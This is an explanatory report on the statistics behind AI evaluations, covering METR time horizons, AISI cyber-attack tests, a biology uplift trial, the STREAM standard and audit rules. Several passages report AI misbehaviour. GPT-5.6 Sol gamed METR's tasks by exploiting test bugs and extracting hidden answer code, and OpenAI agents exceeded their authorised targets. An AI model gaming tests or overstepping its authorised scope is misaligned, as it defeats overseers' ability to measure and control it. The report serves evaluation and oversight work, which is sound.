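The two models in the example show why this affected strong models most. The penalty applies only to the slope, so the flatter curve must still predict the same total number of passes. The older model passed half its attempts, so a curve that is 10% flatter still crosses 50% at 2 hours. The newer model passed 25 of 32. To predict that many passes, its flatter curve has to cross 50% at about 16.5 hours, 12% higher than without the penalty. The penalty would lower the horizon of a model that failed most of its attempts.

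The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, has a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, so its previous estimate was at most about 15 hours. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less because their passes and failures were more balanced, though their 80% horizons changed more. METR does not say in the post or in its log of updates who found the mistake.

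Rerunning METR's code, as some journals do for their papers, would not have exposed the fault, because the code produced the published numbers. An auditor could have found it by comparing the code with the equation in the 2025 paper, which has no regularisation penalty. The paper does mention regularisation elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues varied its strength between 0.01 and 0.2 and concluded that the trend was not sensitive to it. This was a useful check of the trend, but they did not try removing the penalty, and they measured its effect on a forecast date, not on each model's horizon. A check on the 2025 models might also have made the problem look minor, because the effect on the 50% horizon grew as models approached the top of the scale.

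### Five answers for Claude Opus 4.6

METR also tested how much other defensible choices would change its results. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive to these choices because few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success rate falls below half.

| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes changed to a pass | about 9 h |
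| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

METR presents the 9-hour result as a demonstration, not an estimate. It implies, oddly, that a model can lower its 50% horizon by doing better on very short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so a few careless failures there fit it very badly. Accommodating them flattens the curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. Removing them makes the curve steeper and nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR tried several other curves, and the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

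Leaving out the public tasks matters because a model could have seen them in training. The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from removing the five machine-learning research tasks that METR's suite takes from RE-Bench, all of which are public. On one of the five, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the gains are legitimate. If so, the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

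The human times are rough too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. When lengths are this uncertain, the tasks listed as longest are likely to include many overestimates, which makes the best models' horizons too long. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. METR stresses that the resulting estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is very uncertain.

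Another bias may run in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that METR counts only successful human attempts, and that people often fail the longer tasks. If the failed attempts would have taken longer to complete than the successful ones, the recorded lengths are too short. Better statistics can't show which bias is larger without more timed attempts.

METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally give estimates within its wide confidence intervals. But most of the alternatives it tried lower the 50% horizon, and a reader who sees only 11 hours 59 minutes and an interval would not know that. The interval accounts for variation in which tasks and attempts were included, but not for errors in the human times or the choice of curve. An auditor with the data could have run most of these alternatives before METR published the estimate. METR ran them itself and published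 the results a month after it added Opus 4.6 to its page.

### Doubling times

METR's chart is better known for its trend than for any single horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 update, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and calculated how long the best models' horizon takes to double. The answer depends on the starting year:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
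|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three figures can be correct if progress has sped up, but the fit from 2024 uses few models and is the least certain. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure but none for the 89-day figure. The 196-day figure combines two versions of the test because METR did not retest models older than GPT-4.

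The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The update lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes growth look faster. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and acknowledges it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks. It disclosed this with the results, so an auditor could have added little except a warning against quoting the 89-day figure alone.

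The March correction affects the trend less than these choices do. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or four to six weeks of progress at the two faster rates. Because the correction lowered the newest horizons most, it probably lengthened the January doubling times slightly.

Errors in the individual horizons also partly cancel out in the trend. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons could still be about right. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend's slope than in any one model's horizon.

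### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon of 20 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length. Its January test has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old test, which had only 14 tasks of 8 hours or more.

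METR (2026) acknowledges the shortage in a progress report, writing that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less and that it must build much longer ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its web page on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As of 2 September, the page had no later additions. METR warns that the page is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in.

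The 16-hour limit also affects people who reuse the data. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to tasks that take a working week or a year. Following METR's rule, it excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from the fit. This avoids bad measurements, but removing the highest values tends to make a rising trend look slower. The paper also states that its uncertainty bands don't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

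### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

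| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a success assumes that the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a failure assumes that it couldn't and may underestimate a model that took a shortcut. Leaving these attempts out requires neither assumption, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure.

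METR considers none of the three estimates robust. An auditor with the pass and fail data could have calculated all three but could not have chosen between them. To choose, METR would need to close the loopholes and test the model again. It would also have to catch all the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success under every rule. METR looks for cheating with language models and keyword searches, and has several people review the flagged attempts.

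METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. This evidence is weaker than a reliable horizon estimate would have been, though METR stated clearly what it relied on.

OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR understood that OpenAI would check it only for confidential information, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

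### Outside criticism

Critics had questioned the method before the correction. In December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that the part of the scale that mattered most that year contained only 14 tasks. The post also showed that the fitted curve matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results poorly. The model's estimated horizon was 59 minutes, yet it passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours. It passed none at tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and these failures pulled the curve below its success rate on the shorter tasks. A plot of the success rates against the fitted curve could have shown this, and Kwa and colleagues had published such plots.

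Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), objected that the tasks were unrealistic and that METR had timed a small, biased sample of its peers. He acknowledged that METR had been upfront about the unrealistic tasks. The choice of people can make a large difference. When METR asked outside contractors to fix problems in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. METR published this comparison in the 2025 paper and now advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An auditor could check that this advice appears beside the chart, but choosing whose time to compare models against is not a statistical question.

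In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026), Kwa agreed that many people overstate the precision of the measurements but defended the core results.

In an October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, refitted METR's public data with a curve that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. To test the curve, they repeatedly left out some task families, fitted it to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing ones. Their method scored better than a straight-line version on every overall measure they tried.

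They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. For several GPT-4-era models, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. An auditor with METR's data could have found this earlier, because the analysis requires no new tests.

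Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they take the human times and the choice of tasks as given. For the strongest models, their curves nearly match the straight-line version, so a better curve does little to improve the estimates at the top of the scale. They also warn that for tasks longer than METR's current ones, difficulty may rise faster or slower with human time. METR would have to recheck this relationship whenever it adds longer tasks.

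## Dangerous-capability results in model reports

In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not as having reached the next level of capability. It also concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to support claims like these that a model cannot do something.

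### Ruling out a danger

A small study rarely finds a significant difference, so a developer who tests very little will usually get a reassuring result. To rule out a danger, the developer has to say beforehand how large an increase would matter and then check that the whole confidence interval lies below that size.

Model A beat model B by 3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.5 to +8.5, so the difference is not statistically significant. Suppose the 400 questions were about growing viruses. The test would rule out a worrying increase if the smallest worrying increase were 10 points, but not if it were 5.

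The usual error rates are also poorly suited to tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of the size the study was designed to find. That makes sense when a false claim does more harm than a missed discovery. With a dangerous capability, a miss can do more harm, because it might help someone build a weapon, while a false alarm might delay a product.

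Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Releasing it without safeguards has an expected harm of q × (harm from a miss), and restricting it has an expected harm of (1 − q) × (harm from a false alarm). If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, restricting is the better choice whenever q is above 1/20, or 5%, so a developer who waits for strong evidence of danger would act much too late. With one-sided tests, a study can change its error rates from 5% false alarms and 20% misses to 20% false alarms and 5% misses, with about the same number of participants or questions.

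More data don't help if the test can't detect an improvement. For its o3 report, OpenAI used the easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no increase in risk. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been too close to its ceiling to separate the two models, and an auditor would not have discovered this by recalculating the 59%.

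### No failures in n trials

The most reassuring test result is that a dangerous behaviour never occurs. Even then, the true failure rate could be above zero, and a short derivation shows how high it could be.

Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

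(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 50 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. (The Wilson interval for 50 clean trials reached about 7% because it leaves only 2.5% above the upper limit, which raises the 3 to 3.7.) With very few trials the approximation is too high, giving 30% for ten trials when the exact answer is 26%.

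The rule also applies to successes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, lists a private set of 23 hacking challenges in a table of companies' safety tests. A model that solved none of them could still have a success rate of about 12% on similar challenges.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test on which GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases. Even if that test had 1,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures for every million difficult or impossible tasks that users give the model. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 at the same confidence level, OpenAI would need about 300,000 trials with no failures.

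The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the scenario largely determines the outcome, the effective number of trials is close to 20 and the upper bound is about 14%. Attackers look for inputs on which a model fails, so a failure rate measured on typical inputs is weak evidence of the rate on inputs that attackers choose.

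### Three attempts out of ten, then six

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model.

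| | Finished | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint (April) | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The success rate doubled, but chance could easily explain the change. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes in 20 attempts would be split between them by luck, and the earlier checkpoint would get three or fewer 18.5% of the time. Fisher's exact test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which gives p = 0.37.

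Each checkpoint had ten attempts, so the newer one would have had to succeed in nine for the difference to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per checkpoint. That would be expensive, since each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

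AISI had further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. AISI's April post doesn't state how many attempts the earlier checkpoint made. If it also made ten, the second simulation alone gives p = 0.21, and an exact test that combines both simulations gives about 0.07, which is moderate evidence of improvement and stronger than the evidence from either simulation alone.

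For a question about danger, however, the comparison matters less than the successes themselves. A single success proves, without a significance test, that the model can complete the attack under these conditions. Even the low end of the interval is alarming. If the earlier checkpoint's true success rate were only 11%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 30% success rate, the chance would be 97%.

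The test conditions limit the conclusion much more than the sample size does. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably raise its success rate.

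AISI was similarly careful with the failure on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned that the result doesn't necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A developer that reported only "the model could not complete our industrial test" would have been accurate but would have falsely reassured readers, and the newer checkpoint's three successes would have surprised them a month later.

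### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests on models alone can't show whether a person with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

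Using harmless materials, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). The researchers registered this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

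Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. But the tasks were far harder than expected, and only nine people completed them. With so few successes, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would miss such an effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

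Hong and colleagues then analysed all five tasks together, using a statistical model chosen after they had seen the results. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and lets the effect of AI help vary by task, while pulling the separate task estimates towards a common average. It estimates that the success rate on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with language models as without them, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying inside that interval. People often wrongly interpret confidence intervals in this way.

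The two results are compatible, although one ratio is below 1 and the other above, because they measure different things. The first compares how many people completed all three core tasks. The second estimates the effect on an average task and draws on many more successes. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. The pooled analysis puts even the core-task ratio above 1, at 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), because it uses the results of the other tasks to adjust the estimate from only nine completions. The original comparison and the estimate for a typical task have the same upper limit, 2.62, by coincidence.

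A fair summary would start with the counts, four of 77 and five of 76, and the interval from 0.24 to 2.62. It would then give the 1.42 with its own interval and explain that the researchers chose this analysis afterwards. Both intervals include no effect and a doubling, so it would be unfair to conclude either that language models don't help novices or that they make novices 1.4 times as successful.

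Hong and colleagues mostly follow this approach. Their abstract gives both results, and they discuss the low power at length. In a few places they claim more than the data support. They write that language models "did improve" cell culture, but the difference was not significant among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), but people who stay in a trial may differ from those who leave, so this comparison loses some of the protection of randomization. Both p-values are one-sided, so two-sided values would be roughly twice as large. A one-sided test is defensible in a safety study because it makes harm easier to detect.

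They also report that people with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people again. Their analysis of how far each person got in each task is more informative. It gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that language models helped people get further.

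An auditor would also want to know why the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level after the trial had ended. They say the original mark was unrealistic with the materials supplied, and that they changed it before learning who was in which group, so nobody could have chosen the new mark to favour one result.

The trial found a difference in completion rates of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7. This rules out an increase of 30 points but not a doubling from 6.6% to 13%, so whether the trial is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the data could report the same trial as proof of safety or as inconclusive.

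Even a precise result would apply only to the models and people in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a 2025 checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Its three lead authors each extended a colleague's earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. McCaslin and colleagues also had five people grade two real model reports against a late draft to find ambiguous wording in it.

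The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions the model answered |
| Elicitation | 3 | What prompts, tools and computing budget the model had |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the score is and how many runs it covers |
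| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | What results would have changed the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives, since a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details. A report gets 1 point for meeting the minimum and including all or most of the further details, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. For dangerous details, a statement from an independent body is enough.

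The uncertainty criterion requires at least a suitable measure, such as a standard error or a confidence interval, with the confidence level stated. Full credit also requires the number of runs. These requirements would fix the unlabelled error bars common in launch posts, but they let the developer choose the measure, so a standard error that ignores clustering would get full credit.

One of the standard's own example answers illustrates the difficulty with an invented score of 47.3%, averaged over ten runs, and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. In another invented example, the standard deviation between runs is 8.2 points. Averaging ten such runs gives an interval of about plus or minus 5 points, almost exactly as wide as the first. That interval would describe how the model does on these particular questions. On a test of 48 questions, as used elsewhere in the examples, an interval that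 also allowed for the choice of questions could be more than twice as wide.

STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, not trials with human participants like the one by Hong and colleagues. For such trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice and refer developers to established guidelines such as CONSORT.

### Grades for real reports

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers usually graded each test independently, then all three settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria they summarised, 16 were met at least partially by at least one test in one of the reports, and eight were met fully. No single test came close to meeting 16. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partially, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and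 the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Yet the Gemini report was the one that gave intervals for the virology test, so good statistics and good documentation don't necessarily go together.

None of the three reports stated what combination of results would have led the developer to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether the developer decided what would count as dangerous before or after it saw the scores.

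All three graders helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They also chose companies that already disclosed more than most. A wider comparison by the Future of Life Institute covers what eight developers reported about elicitation. It lists methods such as extra tools or repeated attempts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "Not Mentioned" for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max.

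Allowing repeated attempts can raise a score substantially. OpenAI reported some of GPT-5's hacking results as "pass@12", which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge in one attempt out of five would pass it this way 93% of the time. Both the single-attempt rate and the pass@12 rate are useful, but readers need to know which one is reported.

No published grading seems to cover the AISI posts of April and May 2026. McCaslin and colleagues count reports by safety institutes as model reports, and they expect much of the standard to suit cybersecurity as well. A strict application of the uncertainty criterion gives these grades:

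| Result | Uncertainty shown | Runs stated | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, hacking challenges | None in the text or captions | Yes | 0 |
| April, 3 of 10 attacks | Lowest and highest run at each budget | Yes | 0 |
| May, length of hacking tasks | Labelled 95% bands | No | 0.5 |
| May, 6 of 10 attacks | Lowest and highest run at each budget | Yes | 0 |

The range from the lowest to the highest run tends to widen as the number of runs grows, while a confidence interval narrows. The range also describes the number of steps completed, not the share of attempts that succeeded. A lenient grader might still accept it as a measure of uncertainty.

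The May post gets half a point for a careful analysis. AISI estimated 80% time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for software, and computed the uncertainty bands by resampling both tasks and runs. AISI also warns that only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, but a perfect record on six tasks is compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on similar tasks, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

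The posts deserve higher scores than zero. STREAM counts the number of runs only towards full credit, so a report that gives it without an interval gets the same grade as one that gives neither. Yet readers can calculate the interval from "3 of 10", which they often can't do from a percentage with an unexplained error bar. AISI could earn full credit for the attack results by adding the Wilson intervals, which would take a few words each.

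## Auditing developers' results before publication

A developer could meet every STREAM criterion and still publish a wrong number, because nobody has to recalculate it. By December 2026, several laws and agreements gave outsiders a role in checking AI companies, but none appears to require anyone to check the statistics in a model report before the model is released.

| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Status in December 2026 |
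|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Run their own tests for serious risks | Voluntary, in use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit compliance once a year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Audit internal controls, if a developer wants an audit | Signed, not yet fully in effect |
| White House Accord | Assess whether safety controls work | Voluntary, auditors due by the end of the month |
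| OpenAI's agreements with evaluators | Study models and monitoring inside the company | Announced in November |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess the most serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. They can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on these models was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

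Companies that sign the code promise evaluations with internal validity, meaning the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A company may demonstrate this with "large enough sample sizes" and by "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", but these are examples from a list that also includes rerunning tests and blinding graders. The code sets no minimum sample size, and a company could ignore power and cite something else on the list.

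Companies must give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they release the model, or in some cases up to 15 business days later, so the office may not see the results before the public gets the model. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

The code also requires companies to bring in independent evaluators, who run their own tests but are not asked to check the company's numbers. A company can skip outside evaluation if it can't find anyone qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has been through the process.

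One condition of the second exemption is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". If a company took this to mean that the difference must not be statistically significant, a model that was really 3 points more capable would pass about four times out of five on the 400-question benchmark. The code guards against this by calling for a wide safety margin where measurements are uncertain, but it doesn't specify a width. An auditor with little time should start with this comparison, because it can remove the requirement for any outside testing.

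### American laws and the White House Accord

Illinois passed the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). These companies must disclose the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The auditor checks compliance with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had published its results without checking whether they were correct.

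DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law entitles auditors to all the materials they need, but an annual audit comes too late for most announcements. A company that releases a model every two months could publish six model reports between audits.

California's laws regulate auditors instead of requiring audits. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law must register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A statistician who only recalculates benchmark scores would probably not have to. In a voluntary second tier, the state gives credentials to "independent verification organizations", which a California State Assembly analysis calls "effectively super-auditors". Nine days after signing the laws, the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward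 by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing these organisations inside AI companies.

The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also concerns controls. It has an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). It names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The companies met White House officials again on 3 December. They promised to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement directly.

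Evaluators who work inside a company could do more. The news agency ANI reported that in September Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which can see saved versions of models, source code and evaluation data, depending on their task (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

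Transluce's assignment is the closest to a statistical audit. It will examine OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended, and look for gaps and possible improvements. With the evaluation data, it could also recompute the published scores, but this isn't among the plans ITPro describes. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would embed outside evaluators at the leading companies by law, and OpenAI supports it (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

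### Proposals for audits and preregistration

Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose a much broader kind of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. They could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed.

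The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. A statistical audit alone would fall near the bottom of this scale, because the auditor works from files the developer supplies and could miss invented results.

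Other proposals concern how evaluations are documented. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to state who they are, what access they had and who reviewed their work. *Evaluation Cards* would put the results and settings of different evaluations into a common format. Both proposals would make an auditor's job easier but would not require anyone to recalculate a score.

Preregistration means recording the plan before the evaluation, which deals with choices that an auditor can't easily reconstruct afterwards. PREP-Eval is a proposed protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. A useful plan would name the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the main comparison and the result that would change the company's conclusion about risk. The company can keep the plan secret at first and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone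 who later receives the file can use the hash to check that the plan hasn't changed.

Writing the plan can also show, before anyone runs the test, that it is too small. Suppose a company wants to rule out a 10-point increase in a dangerous skill, using 50 tasks. From earlier tests, it expects the old and new models to get different results on 14 of them. If the two models score the same overall, the standard error of the difference is √(0.28/50) = 7.5 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.645 × 7.5 = 12.3 points, so even a tie wouldn't rule out the 10-point increase.

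With 76 tasks, a tie would just be enough. But two equally capable models often won't tie exactly. To have an 80% chance of ruling out the increase when the models really are equal, the company would need about 173 tasks:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.28 / 0.10² ≈ 173

Preregistration suits the final test better than the work leading up to it, because developers test a model repeatedly during training and should change their prompts if they find that the prompts are holding the model back. The plan can treat this earlier work as exploration and specify only the final run. If a model does something dangerous in a test that wasn't in the plan, the company still has to deal with it.

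### Auditing one sentence

Suppose a developer writes in a draft announcement that its new model shows "a significant improvement" at repairing laboratory software, solving 62% of the tasks, up from 54% for the old model. A statistical audit of this claim has seven steps.

The auditor first lists the claims. This sentence contains three: the two scores and the word "significant". A full model report might contain hundreds, so the auditor ranks them by how much depends on them, starting with those that support the decision to release the model.

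Next, the auditor checks whether the published scores are possible for a test of this size. The developer says the test had 50 tasks and that the scores come from one run per model. Solving 31 of 50 tasks gives 62% and solving 27 gives 54%, so both scores are possible.

The auditor then recomputes the scores from the results on individual tasks. This requires a file with one row per model and task, and the auditor looks for missing rows, duplicates and crashes. If two of the old model's failures were really server crashes, for example, leaving them out would raise its score to 27 of 48, or 56%, and cut the lead from 8 points to about 6. Here, the file is clean:

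| | Old model solved it | Old model failed |
|---|---|---|
| **New model solved it** | 22 | 9 |
| **New model failed** | 5 | 14 |

The fourth step is to check the interval and the comparison. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.54 × 0.46/50 + 0.62 × 0.38/50) = 0.098

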